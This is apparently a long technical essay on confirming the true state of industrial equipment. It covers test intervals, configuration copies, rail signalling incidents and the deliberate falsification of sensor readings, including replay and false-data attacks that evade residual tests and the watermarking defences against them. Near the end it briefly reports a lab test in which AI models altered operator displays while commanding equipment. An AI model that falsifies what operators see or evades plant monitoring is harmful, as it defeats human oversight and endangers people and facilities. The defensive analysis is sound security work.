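The researchers then estimated *a* from errors that student operators made while raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. The estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate is based on only one or two students who failed both actions. If no student had failed both, the estimate would be zero, and the published examples include no such pairs.

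The assumed value of *N* may also inflate the results. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, although the students failed the first action in these pairs in roughly 6% to 33% of trials. In one pair, students failed the second action in 25% of the trials where they had failed the first, which gives an *a* of 25%. If they would have failed the second action 15% of the time anyway, the same result would give an *a* of 12%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and list the assumed *N* among its limitations.

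The experiment also measured one person doing two tasks in a row, not one person checking another. In its regression, the two actions were less dependent when they took place in different parts of the interface. That fits the advice to have a second checker use a separate source, but doesn't establish it. The same doubts apply to any figure for two AI checkers that share a model or a data feed.

### How a test result ages

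A line-up check shows a standby valve's position, but not whether the valve will move. A periodic test shows whether it moves on the day of the test. In the following weeks, the valve can seize or its motor can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose such hidden failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the plant tests the valve every *T* hours, and each test finds and repairs any failure. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when that number is small. The chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero to *λT*, so its average over the interval is

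(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2.

With *λ* = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (every 8,760 hours), the average is 0.00876, or about 0.9%.

The average is useful for comparing test schedules, but someone about to rely on the valve should use the age of the last result. The chance of a hidden failure rises from about 0.005% the day after the test to 0.4% after three months and nearly 1.8% the day before the next test. A database entry that contains only "test passed" doesn't show this increase.

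The same formula applies to a valve's position indicator light. The code behind the Susquehanna guidance required someone to compare the indicator with the valve every two years. If the indicator fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the average chance that it has failed is also about 0.9% with that test interval.

A valve line-up record can go out of date faster than equipment wears, because people move valves. Suppose a sheet lists 200 valves, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of an unrecorded change. The chance that at least one entry is wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, after one month and 70% after six. Even then, each entry is more than 99% likely to be right, so a person who spot-checks five valves will probably find nothing wrong. An AI agent that plans a start-up from the stored line-up needs the date of each entry as much as the valve's recorded position.

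A test makes a record current only if someone notices the result. According to the NRC, a stop valve in Susquehanna Unit 2's high-pressure emergency cooling system closed unexpectedly during a routine test in December 1999. The utility did not identify the closure until about four months later, when the valve did the same thing on 5 April 2000.

### Partial-stroke tests

Some valves can't make a full test stroke while the plant is running. An emergency shutdown valve on a fuel line stays open for years and must close on demand, but closing it for a test would stop the plant. The control system can instead run a partial-stroke test, moving the valve perhaps 10% or 20% of the way towards closed and then reopening it.

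That movement can reveal a seized stem, a failed solenoid or a lack of force from the actuator. It can't show that the disc will reach its seat or stop the flow when it gets there. If *C* is the share of hidden failures that the partial test can detect, *T*ₚ the interval between partial tests and *T*𝒻 the interval between full ones, the average chance that the valve has failed is about

*Cλ T*ₚ/2 + (1 − *C*)*λ T*𝒻/2.

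With the same failure rate as before and a *C* of 60%, adding a partial test every three months to the yearly full test reduces the average from 0.88% to 0.48%. If a plant uses the partial tests to justify extending the full test interval to three years, the average rises to 1.18%, which is worse than with yearly full tests alone.

The calculation depends heavily on *C*, which engineers have to estimate from how the plant's valves fail. If they assume 90% in the three-year case when the true value is 60%, they calculate an average of 0.46%, less than half the real figure. A partial test may also shut the plant down if the valve moves too far.

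### Tests that cause the errors they look for

Testing can damage equipment or leave it in the wrong state. The formula *λT*/2, by which more frequent testing seems safer, leaves out these effects. At Salem Unit 2, a worker left a trip valve unlatched after a routine pump test. At Browns Ferry, the utility concluded that pressure trapped during testing had helped to tear the valve disc from its stem.

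A fuller estimate adds two terms. If the equipment is unavailable for *τ* hours during each test, it loses a fraction *τ*/*T* of its time. If staff leave it in the wrong state with probability *h*, and nobody notices until the next test, the error adds about *h* to the average, regardless of the interval. The total is then roughly

*λT*/2 + *τ*/*T* + *h*.

The table uses the same *λ*, a two-hour test, and an invented *h* of 0.3%.

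| Test interval | Hidden failures | Time in test | Left in wrong state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.02% | 1.19% | 0.30% | 1.51% |
| Three months | 0.22% | 0.09% | 0.30% | 0.61% |
| One year | 0.88% | 0.02% | 0.30% | 1.20% |

The total is lowest when the interval between tests is about two months (the square root of 2*τ*/*λ*), and weekly testing gives a higher total than yearly testing. Changing the interval does not reduce the last error, but a good independent check after each test does. If the check catches nine wrong positions in ten, that error falls to 0.03%.

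Kelly and Boring call errors of this kind latent errors, meaning conditions that exist unnoticed well before an accident begins. Their course cites a 2002 NRC study of 37 operating events. The study counted nine latent errors from inadequate testing after maintenance. In configuration management, the work of keeping equipment and records in agreement, it counted six latent errors and one active error. The events were not a random sample of plant operation, so the counts can't provide a value for *h*.

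The risk grows when one test disturbs two lines that are supposed to back each other up, as the test on 26 March did at Three Mile Island. If both lines are tested on the same day each year, random hidden failures would disable both at once for an average of (*λT*)²/3 of the time, or about 1 part in 10,000. If the same worker restores both lines and the two restorations are highly dependent, the chance of leaving both in the wrong state is 0.003 × (1 + 0.003)/2, or about 15 in 10,000. Testing the lines six months apart reduces the figure for random hidden failures only to 0.64 in 10,000. It helps more by allowing a different worker to restore the second line on another day, and the second test may reveal that the first line is still shut.

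## Checking settings, logic and temporary changes

A worker at the tank can see whether its drain valve is shut, but not whether its setpoint is 2.5 metres. A setting has no moving part to trip a limit switch, and the same number is often stored in several memories. To confirm a setting, a person or program has to know which copy it is reading and whether the controller is using that copy.

### Accepted, stored, loaded and in force

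Suppose an operator lowers the tank's level setpoint from 3.0 metres to 2.5. The write is accepted when the receiving device replies that the request was valid. The new value is stored when it is in memory that survives a loss of power, loaded when it is in the working memory that the control program reads, and in force when the program is using it to position the inlet valve. Each of these can be true without the others. Some controllers, for example, load a new value at once but store it only when an engineer saves it.

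| What happens | Where 2.5 m ends up | What governs the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The controller has a lower limit of 2.6 m and clips the value without an error | Nowhere; the controller stores and loads 2.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Nobody saves the change, and the power fails overnight | In working memory until the failure | 3.0 m after the restart |
| The loop is in manual | Stored and loaded | The valve opening that a person last set |
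| The standby controller never receives the change | In the main controller only | 3.0 m once the standby takes over |
| A technician later enters 2.8 m at the local panel and logs nothing | In the plant's settings database only | 2.8 m |

A check right after the write can find the clipped value. It will find the unsaved change and the outdated standby only if it also reads the stored copy and the standby's copy, because in both cases the working value is correct at that moment. The panel change happens later, so only a repeated comparison can find it.

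### Speed restrictions lost in a restart

A railway in Wales lost safety settings at a restart in October 2017, although staff had a read-back procedure meant to prevent this. On the Cambrian lines, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. It stored permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but a restart cleared the temporary ones, so a second system had to upload them again each time.

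*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happened after one such restart, shortly after 23:00 on 19 October. The upload failed, but the display in the control centre still showed the temporary speed restrictions as applied, and signallers allowed normal running to resume. Four trains ran over the line the next morning. Nobody was hurt, but the fourth train went at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing time to see a train coming. Its driver was the first of the four to report a fault with his display.

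The designers knew that the automatic upload was not reliable enough by itself, so they required signallers to compare the restrictions on the display with a printed list before releasing trains. But a single software thread handled both the upload and the feedback to the display. When it failed, the display kept the values from before the restart, which matched the printed list. RAIB found that neither of the two requirements documents it examined required the feedback to take a different path from the upload. A corrupted database probably caused the thread to fail, but staff deleted the database and the logs were overwritten before anyone could investigate.

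Staff eventually re-entered the restrictions by hand. They then ran a test train at reduced speed, and its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared in the cab. This was a much better check than the comparison with the printed list because the driver could see the settings where they took effect. A French high-speed line using a related system had avoided the problem by moving temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart.

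### Running, intended and operational configuration

The clearest formal separation of these copies comes from network equipment such as internet routers. Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues (2018) define it in *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8342. *Network Management Datastore Architecture Published*, a notice from a Constructor University group that worked on the document, explains that engineers had repeatedly run into trouble because a configuration value could mean different things at different stages of processing.

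The standard divides the configuration among conceptual stores:

| Datastore | What it holds | At a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A draft that people can edit without affecting the device | Usually lost |
| Startup | The configuration that the device loads when it boots | Usually kept |
| Running | The current configuration, which may include templates and parts marked inactive | Reloaded from startup, or kept if the device has permanent storage and no separate startup store |
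| Intended | What the device is trying to apply, after it has filled in templates and dropped inactive parts | Rebuilt from running |
| Operational | The values that the device is using, together with status information | Not kept |

When an engineer configures a network port on a plug-in card that has not been installed, valid settings appear in the running and intended configurations but not in the operational one, because the port does not exist yet. If the engineer marks the settings inactive, they stay in the running configuration but also disappear from the intended one. A deleted setting can remain in the operational configuration until the device closes the connections that depend on it, so a check made too early may find both old and new values.

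Each value in the operational store can also carry a label showing its origin, such as the intended configuration, another system, a default or "unknown". On the tank, this label would distinguish a setpoint of 2.5 metres that the operator wrote from one that an outer control loop supplied.

A program can compare the intended settings with the operational ones to see how much of a change has taken effect. If a value is missing from the operational settings, the device is normally not using it. But Bjorklund and colleagues also let a device leave out settings it cannot report accurately, so the program first has to confirm that the device reports the setting at all. The meaning of "in use" also depends partly on the device's maker. Plant controllers seldom divide their memory this neatly, but an engineer can still check what is in the draft, what will load at the next restart, and what the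 controller's program is using now.

### Device shadows and automatic correction

Cloud services for connected devices use a simpler division. A device shadow is a document in the cloud that represents a device even when the device is offline. In the version run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, applications write to a "desired" section and the device writes to a "reported" section. If the tank's controller had such a shadow, a change of setpoint would go like this:

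1. An application writes 2.5 metres into the desired section.
2. AWS checks the request, updates the document, and sends out an "accepted" message and a "delta" message containing the difference between desired and reported.
3. The controller receives the delta and changes its setpoint.
4. The controller writes 2.5 metres into the reported section, and the delta disappears.

According to AWS's *Interacting with shadows*, "accepted" in step 2 refers to the document, and the controller may be switched off at the time. The web interface returns its success code at the same point, so an AI agent that stops there has confirmed only that its request was recorded.

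Step 4 is better evidence, but it depends on how the controller's software fills in the reported section. Software that copies the desired value into that section will clear the delta without changing anything, just as the light at Three Mile Island followed the close signal. The reported value may also be old. AWS's *Device Shadow service documents* explains that each property has its own timestamp, so a reader can work out the value's age.

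An application can also send a version number with its update. If another program has changed the document in the meantime, AWS rejects the update as a conflict. This protects changes that pass through the shadow, but not a change a technician makes at the panel unless the controller reports it.

A reconciliation loop adds automatic correction. It reads the desired and reported values, issues commands to remove any difference, waits, and repeats. This works well in data centres, where the usual correction is to start another copy of a crashed program, but in a plant the difference may be deliberate.

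For example, a technician replacing the tank's level sensor might force the PLC to use a fixed level of 3.0 metres. If the approved configuration contains no forced values, a reconciliation loop would remove this one. If the PLC then read the disconnected sensor as an empty tank, it would open the inlet valve fully. Or a worker might switch off a pump to clear its strainer while the desired state is still "running". A lock on the breaker should stop the loop from restarting the pump, but if the worker has locked the wrong breaker, the loop will restart the pump while the worker is beside it.

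Reconciliation can also work against the plant's own controls. When an outer control loop adjusts the tank's level setpoint every few minutes, a program that enforces a fixed setpoint of 2.5 metres will keep undoing the adjustments.

For these reasons, it is sensible to compare a plant's recorded and actual values continuously, but often not to correct differences automatically. A program can safely correct a mislabelled display or a drifting clock. If a correction would move equipment or alter a protection, the program should raise an alarm and let a person find out why the values differ.

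### Read-back, checksums and comparison with a baseline

In a read-back, a person or program writes a value to the controller and then reads it back. This catches a clipped or rejected write, provided the value comes from the controller and not from the SCADA server's own copy. The comparison needs a tolerance because the two values can differ slightly even after a successful write. For example, if a controller stores levels from 0 to 5 metres as whole numbers from 0 to 4,095, then 2.5 metres is stored as 2,048 and reads back as 2.5006 metres. A tolerance of a millimetre or two is enough in this case.

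A read-back does not catch a mistake that affects the write and the read in the same way. If the controller expects a percentage of the 5-metre range, a written value of 2.5 means 12.5 centimetres but still reads back as 2.5.

Control logic is too long to check value by value, so engineers use a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole program. If a random fault alters the program, a good 32-bit checksum has about one chance in 4.3 billion of staying the same. A changed checksum shows that something is different but not what. Depending on the controller, the checksum may leave out setpoints and forced values, so an unchanged checksum doesn't prove that the controller will behave as before.

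To find out what has changed, an engineer copies the program out of the controller and compares it with an approved baseline. The comparison can reveal that somebody removed an interlock during a repair and never restored it, but it can't reveal an error in the baseline itself. If someone saves a new baseline without reviewing the differences, the approved version will also lack the interlock.

A functional test shows whether the controller acts on the setting. Suppose an engineer has raised the tank's high-level alarm from 3.5 metres to 3.9. A technician feeds the PLC a simulated level of 3.85 metres, which should not sound the alarm, and then 3.95, which should. Both steps are necessary, since a dead alarm would pass the first and an alarm still set at 3.5 would pass the second. The drawback is that the technician has to disconnect the real sensor and must remember to reconnect it.

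### A correct setpoint on a loop in manual

At 10:00 the tank's level is 3.0 metres. Water leaves at a steady 20 cubic metres an hour and enters at the same rate. An operator or an AI agent writes a new setpoint of 2.5 metres, the controller accepts it, and a read-back returns 2.5. But someone left the loop in manual after maintenance.

In automatic, suppose the controller cuts the inflow by 40 cubic metres an hour for each metre that the level is above the setpoint. The tank has an area of 10 square metres, so the excess level shrinks with a time constant of 10/40 of an hour, or 15 minutes:

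*h*(*t*) = 2.5 + 0.5 e^(−*t*/15),

where *h* is the level in metres and *t* the time in minutes. The table ignores the valve's own travel time.

| Time | Setpoint read back | Automatic: inflow and level | Manual: inflow and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | 2.5 m | 1.3 m³/h, 2.97 m | 20 m³/h, 3.00 m |
| 10:10 | 2.5 m | 9.7 m³/h, 2.76 m | 20 m³/h, 3.00 m |
| 10:40 | 2.5 m | 18.6 m³/h, 2.53 m | 20 m³/h, 3.00 m |

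The read-back is the same in every row, whichever mode the loop is in. After one minute the levels differ by only 3 centimetres, which waves in the tank could hide, but the inflows differ by almost 19 cubic metres an hour, so the inlet flow is the quickest process evidence. Reading the loop's mode along with its setpoint would be quicker still. If nobody checks the inlet flow or the mode, a 40-minute discrepancy alarm on the level will sound at 10:40.

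The agent may respond to the lack of movement by writing a lower setpoint, such as 2.0 metres. That also reads back correctly, and still nothing happens. If an operator returns the loop to automatic at 15:00, the valve will shut at once and the tank will drain towards a level nobody wanted.

### The wires left in place at Waterloo

At 05:42 on 15 August 2017, a set of points sent a passenger train leaving London Waterloo into the side of a stationary engineering train at 13 mph (21 km/h). No injuries were reported. The driver had a green signal, and the signaller's panel showed the points correctly set. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) traces both false indications to four wires that a tester had arranged, and probably fitted himself, two days earlier.

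Platforms 1 to 10 were closed for rebuilding. To test the altered signalling, engineers had installed a test desk that could imitate trackside equipment, including the set of points numbered 1524. These points had three pairs of moving ends, A, B and C, meant to move together. When the desk was installed in 2016, one detection circuit ran through all three pairs and fed two relays. In June 2017 engineers rewired it so that A and B fed one relay and C fed the other. The railway was still safe, because a signal could clear only if both relays agreed. But nobody had updated the test desk, which was now connected only to the relay for A and B.

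On 13 August the missing signal for C held up the testing. The tester in the relay room solved this by wiring the two circuits together. The wires were still there when the test desk was disconnected and trains returned the next morning, so either detector could operate both relays.

Trains ran safely all day on 14 August because the points were already in the normal position and nothing moved them. At about 01:40 the next night, other testers twice called the points to reverse and back to normal. The C ends were clamped under the engineering train. The test plan required the A and B ends to be clamped too, but no one had ever been assigned to do it.

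| | Actual position of A and B | Actual position of C | Indicated by both relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Points called to reverse | Reverse | Normal | Reverse |
| Points called back to normal | Stopped partway | Normal | Normal |

In the last row, the false feedback also caused the wrong position. As A and B began to return, current from C's detector falsely indicated that they had arrived, so the system cut the power to their motor. This left the ends unlocked between the two tracks. Two incoming trains passed over them from the other direction and pushed them aside without any sign of trouble.

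The second row was a chance to find the fault. The testers believed all three ends were clamped in normal, so an indication of "reverse" should have been impossible. Their test did not require them to watch that indication, and they noticed nothing unusual. On 13 August a colleague had checked that the indication appeared when it should, but nobody had checked that it also disappeared correctly.

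### Recording and removing temporary changes

The tester told RAIB that he had not recorded the wires because he expected them to come out with the rest of the test desk, though he did not know when. He had copied a similar fix on another set of points, 1514, where a different tester had written a log entry reminding the person in charge to remove the wires. The rules required that person to close every such entry, or defer it if that was safe, before trains returned, but the wires on 1524 had no entry.

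Testers could also use straps, which are numbered wires that they sign out in a register and count back in. The tester chose ordinary wire because he wanted the fix to last beyond his shift, so the register could have shown every strap returned while the four wires were still in place. A register can show which recorded changes remain, but someone has to search the equipment to find unrecorded ones.

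Railway engineers do this with a wire count, in which they compare the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the drawings. The practice followed the Clapham Junction accident of 1988, in which a redundant wire touched other circuitry and 35 people died. At Waterloo, no count was due until the end of the closure. A count would have been difficult because the drawings left out the test desk's wiring, which was attached to 664 terminals, so anyone looking for the four dangerous wires would have had to work through hundreds of harmless discrepancies. A baseline comparison on a PLC has the same weakness if engineers leave old, approved differences in the list.

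RAIB found that following the existing rules would have prevented the accident, and its three recommendations concern skills and attitudes rather than equipment. *Collision at London Waterloo*, a letter from the rail regulator (Stewart, 2022), lists all three as implemented.

Process plants make the same kinds of temporary change. A bypass switches off a protection or an interlock, a forced value replaces a live signal with a fixed one, and a jumper is a wire that joins two terminals. A signal forced to "closed" can make the read-back and the display show "closed" and keep the discrepancy alarm from sounding, so the record of the force may be the only warning. A useful record of a temporary change gives its exact location, the protections affected, the owner, the reason, the expiry time and what protects the plant in the meantime. For a bypassed high-level trip, this protection could be a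 person who watches the level and has authority to stop the pump.

An entry with no expiry time tends to stay open because each shift assumes that an earlier one still needs the bypass. Any program that compares or corrects settings also needs access to the register. Without it, an AI agent that finds a forced value can't tell whether the value is part of a calibration in progress or was left over from earlier work.

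Removing a force needs as much care as installing it. When a technician releases a forced level of 3.0 metres, the PLC immediately acts on the sensor's reading. If that reading is wrong, the inlet valve may open or shut, so the technician should first compare the reading with the actual level. After the release, a functional test should show that the protection works again. The entry should stay open until then, and preferably someone other than the person who removed the force should close it.

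## Deliberate falsification of displayed state

A technician calibrating equipment might force the tank's level signal to 3.0 metres, which makes the display wrong for an afternoon, and may record the change in the register. An intruder can force the same signal without recording it and choose a value that matches the other readings. Accidental faults occur independently of the surrounding checks, so a stuck switch eventually disagrees with a flow meter. Someone who chooses the false value can avoid that disagreement if the flow reading passes through equipment they also control.

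How many checks can be made to agree depends on where along the signal path the intruder has control:

| What the intruder controls | What can be made to agree | What stays unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Display software | Symbols and trends on that screen | The SCADA database, the PLC and the field instruments |
| SCADA server or gateway | Every display, the historian, alarms calculated on the server, and any program that reads the database | A direct reading of the PLC, and gauges at the tank |
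| PLC | All of the above, plus the PLC's own alarms, interlocks and read-backs | Instruments not connected to that PLC, and a look at the valve |
| One sensor or its wire | That signal, wherever it appears | Other instruments, and any balance that includes them |

The second row applies to any AI agent that sees the plant only through the SCADA database, no matter how many data points it compares.

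Combining signals with Bayes' theorem no longer helps either. If an intruder suppresses the flow and temperature signals in the earlier valve example at a shared gateway, their absence is equally likely whether the valve is open or closed. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and ten more instruments behind the same gateway would add no evidence. The example's starting probability of 0.2% is also wrong, because it came from how often valves fail, and the intruder may want the valve open.

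### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

The best-known example of such falsification is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment facility in 2010. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), a paper on defending control systems, Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at abnormally high speeds until they tore themselves apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then looped them to the alarm software and the control room during the attack. The paper is a second-hand source for these events, which prompted much of the research on replayed data.

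Replayed readings are convincing because they are real measurements from an earlier time. They contain realistic noise, and mass balances calculated from them close. A short loop can still be detected, because real measurement noise doesn't repeat. If the loop lasted 21 seconds, a historian that stored a value every second would hold the same 21 numbers over and over, and a program could find the pattern by comparing new data with old. With a 60-second poll, the pattern would repeat every 7 minutes. This search takes little computation, but it finds only loops, and a genuine signal that is heavily rounded can repeat by chance.

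One might expect a residual test to notice a replay once the plant starts to behave differently. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the research, give the condition under which it doesn't. The test's software keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with each reading. When a replay begins, that estimate differs from the one the software held during the recording. At each step, the gap is multiplied by

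(*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*),

where *A* and *B* describe the plant, *C* the sensors, *L* the controller's response and *K* how strongly the estimate follows new readings. If repeated multiplication shrinks the gap, the residuals soon look like those of the recorded period, and the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate. The alarm then sounds no more often than on a normal day. If the gap grows, the detection rate rises to 100%.

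For a single tank with an optimally tuned controller and estimator, both brackets have absolute values below one, so the gap always shrinks. If their product is 0.8, about 1% of the gap remains after 20 steps.

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes tests that agree with the theory, run on a scaled-down city water network with working pumps, tanks and valves. Researchers imitated water theft while replaying normal readings for the signals that the detector used. The residuals for the two pressure sensors stayed within their limits, and the detector missed the theft.

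*DynaMark* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for machine tool controllers, provided the recording was made under the same operating conditions. A replay should therefore be easier to notice at a plant whose load or setpoints change often than at one that runs steadily for months.

### False readings that fit a power grid

A replay requires no knowledge of how the plant works. Someone who knows the plant's model can invent readings instead, and a residual test may not detect those either. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed this for power grids in 2009. In the linear model, the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e* and the residuals are (*I* − *M*)*z*, where *M* turns readings into fitted values. If the false data equals *Hc*, the change in readings that a real change *c* in the grid's state would cause, then, because *MH* = *H*,

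(*I* − *M*)(*z* + *Hc*) = (*I* − *M*)*z*.

The residuals do not change, but the estimated state is wrong by *c*. In the example of three identical lines to a town, true readings of 30, 30, 30 and a total of 90 megawatts fit the model perfectly, and so do false readings of 20, 20, 20 and a total of 60.

Protected measurements, which an intruder cannot alter, limit this. Suppose the meter on line 1 is protected and still reads 30 while the others read 20, 20 and 60. The test statistic *J* rises to 92, above the limit of 7.8. If the protected measurements alone determine the whole state, no false data of this kind can pass, because any change *c* would conflict with at least one of them. A grid with 1,000 junctions has 999 unknown voltage angles in the simplest linear model, so full protection requires protecting at least 999 well-placed measurements. The breaker statuses need protection too,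 because the software builds *H* from them.

The usual method for handling bad data, which removes the reading with the largest normalised residual, can also discard a correct reading. With readings of 30, 20, 20 and 60, the largest normalised residual is 9.6 and belongs to line 1, the only meter that is right. Once that reading is removed, the other three fit perfectly, and the software accepts the false 20 megawatts. An estimator therefore needs to be told which measurements are protected, and it should raise an alarm when other readings conflict with one of them instead of removing the protected measurement.

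### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with CISA and five other agencies, describes intrusions at government, water and energy facilities since at least March 2026. The intruders altered data on operator displays and changed or deleted PLC logic. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without the operators being warned.

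At one site, the altered program kept the logic that downstream equipment needed but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Observing normal operation would probably not have revealed the change, but a functional test of the protection could have. Like NIST, the FBI advises owners to keep a PLC's physical mode switch in "run", but it adds that they should check the program first, because "run" also locks in an altered one. It also advises them to compare running programs with known good copies. An engineer should make the comparison from a clean workstation, since a compromised one could show the original program instead of the altered one.

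In two other cases, the published accounts mention no false readings. On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway. Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025) reports that 500 litres of water a second flowed out for four hours before anyone detected the attack. That is about 7,200 cubic metres. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts the flow at 497 litres a second above the required minimum, and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the river could carry the extra water. The head of Norway's counter-intelligence agency attributed the attack to Russian hackers.

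A discrepancy alarm would not have helped at the dam if the valve obeyed a command, because the commanded, actual and indicated states would all have been "open". An alarm for uncommanded changes would not have sounded either. To catch such a change, a plant also has to check commands against a record of who was authorised to give them, or limit how long a valve may stay open without fresh confirmation.

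The second case occurred in 2026 in the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, an intruder switched valves to manual control and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The intruder had also changed the central controller's credentials, which locked the operators out. Even staff who notice a wrong state may therefore need a way to correct it by hand. The account comes from trade press and relies on Profero, the firm that handled the response.

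Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which AI models could alter operator displays while commanding equipment.

### Adding a random signal to commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 that a controller should add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and check that the sensors respond to it. Replayed sensor readings reflect an old random signal, or none, so they do not match the current one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues class this as active detection because the defender changes the system to expose attacks that passive tests might miss.

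Each minute, the tank's controller might raise or lower the inflow by 0.5 cubic metres an hour, choosing at random. The flow meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre an hour, so nobody could see the change in a single reading. The software multiplies each deviation in the measured flow by the sign of that minute's change and averages the results. The average should be near 0.5 if the readings are live and near zero if they are a replay. In the table, the alarm threshold is halfway between these two values. The calculations assume that the flow settles within each minute, that errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the recording contains an older random signal of the same size.

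| Added signal | Length of test | False alarms per test | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 m³/h | 15 minutes | 17% | 81% |
| ±0.5 m³/h | 1 hour | 2.6% | 96% |
| ±0.5 m³/h | 4 hours | 0.005% | 99.97% |
| ±1 m³/h | 15 minutes | 2.6% | 91% |
| ±1 m³/h | 1 hour | 0.005% | 99.7% |

With one test an hour, a false alarm rate of 2.6% means a false alarm about every 38 hours. Testing over four hours almost eliminates false alarms, but it gives an intruder four hours before the result. A stronger signal shortens the wait but causes more disturbance. In this example, one minute at 0.5 cubic metres an hour changes the level by less than a millimetre. Wear on the valve is a bigger problem, because the signal adds about 260,000 valve movements a year.

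According to Liu and colleagues, adding a signal with variance *q* to one actuator raises the control cost (a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort) by *k*₁*q* and raises the expected value of the detection statistic during a replay by *k*₂*q*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the plant. Doubling the variance therefore doubles both increases. With several actuators, the best signal of this simple type moves them all in one fixed pattern, scaled by a single random number.

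Published tests confirm the trade-off, mostly in simulation. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) simulated a process with two pumps, a valve and a heater. Without a watermark, the replay was never detected. A randomly chosen watermark detected it but significantly reduced control performance. An optimised watermark detected more for the same loss of performance, and designing the controller together with the watermark improved detection further. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes reducing the loss by adding the watermark only periodically. A replay that starts during a pause may go unnoticed until the watermark returns.

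Most of this work assumes a linear plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the design to nonlinear plants, again testing it in simulation. Most designs also require precise knowledge of the plant, which can be costly to obtain, although Liu and colleagues describe a design that learns the plant's parameters while it runs.

Ahmed and colleagues note that the method may be impossible to apply in its current form to pumps and valves with on-off control, because they can't make small adjustments. That would exclude much water treatment equipment, including any inlet valve that can only be open or closed.

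A watermark also has to stay secret. If an intruder controls the PLC that adds it, the check gives no protection. Rubio-Hernán and others, cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues, found that the original schemes fail against more capable adversaries and proposed using several watermarks instead. Passing the test is therefore evidence against a simple replay, but it doesn't prove that the readings are true.

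### Authenticated measurements

Another approach is to authenticate the readings cryptographically instead of disturbing the plant. The instrument attaches a short code calculated from the reading, a counter and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. An altered reading fails the check, and a replayed one has an old counter value. Lost messages and restarted devices can also disrupt the counter sequence, so the receiver should treat a rejected reading as missing, and operators should investigate before concluding that there is an intruder.

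The protection starts only at the device that calculates the code. A plain level sensor only sends a current along a wire, so the PLC has to calculate the code. An intruder who has reprogrammed that PLC can attach a valid code to a false level. Authentication also can't correct an unintentional error. If the limit switch trips too early, the receiver gets an authenticated "closed" from a valve that is still partly open. Many older devices would also need replacing because they lack the computing power or have no place to store a key.

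*A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020) proposes a lighter method, in which filters at the sensor alter its output before it crosses the network and matching filters at the controller restore it. Liu and colleagues explain that sensor watermarks of this type, unlike a random signal added to the commands, don't degrade control when there is no attack. They can also help identify a replay. But Ferrari and Teixeira took inspiration from authentication schemes with weak cryptographic guarantees, so their method is a poor substitute for full cryptography where a device can support it.

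### Sensors outside the control network

If an intruder may control the PLC and everything above it, some evidence has to reach people by another route. On the tank, this could be a float switch near the top, wired directly to a horn and to a telephone dialler with its own battery. The switch reports only that the water is too high, but no change to the PLC or the SCADA server can silence it. A second level transmitter connected to the same PLC would give a more precise reading but would not protect against this intruder.

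This kind of measurement limits harm best when it detects the dangerous condition itself, which is a high level for the tank and might be liquid in the suction line for a compressor. It then doesn't matter which valve or command caused the condition.

Besides its purchase price, a separate sensor on a tank several kilometres from the control room requires a second link, and someone has to test the float as well as the main sensor. Texas City had a high-level switch separate from its transmitter, but the switch had jammed. An engineer can also undo the separation later by feeding the dialler's signal into the SCADA system and disconnecting the telephone line to save money, which puts the switch back on the shared path.

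Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, consider an adversary who can read and modify every existing sensor and actuator channel. They propose adding physical quantities that depend on the plant, and sensors to measure them. The relation between the plant and these quantities keeps changing in a way the adversary doesn't know, which makes it hard to invent matching data. This avoids having to trust a particular channel, but it requires extra equipment and the changing relation must stay secret, so a float and a horn would be far easier to maintain for a single water tank.

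### Process invariants and a local look

A process invariant is a rule that readings must satisfy whenever the plant is working as intended, such as the tank's water balance. Checking one usually needs only software, and the false alarm rate is the same as when checking for accidental faults.

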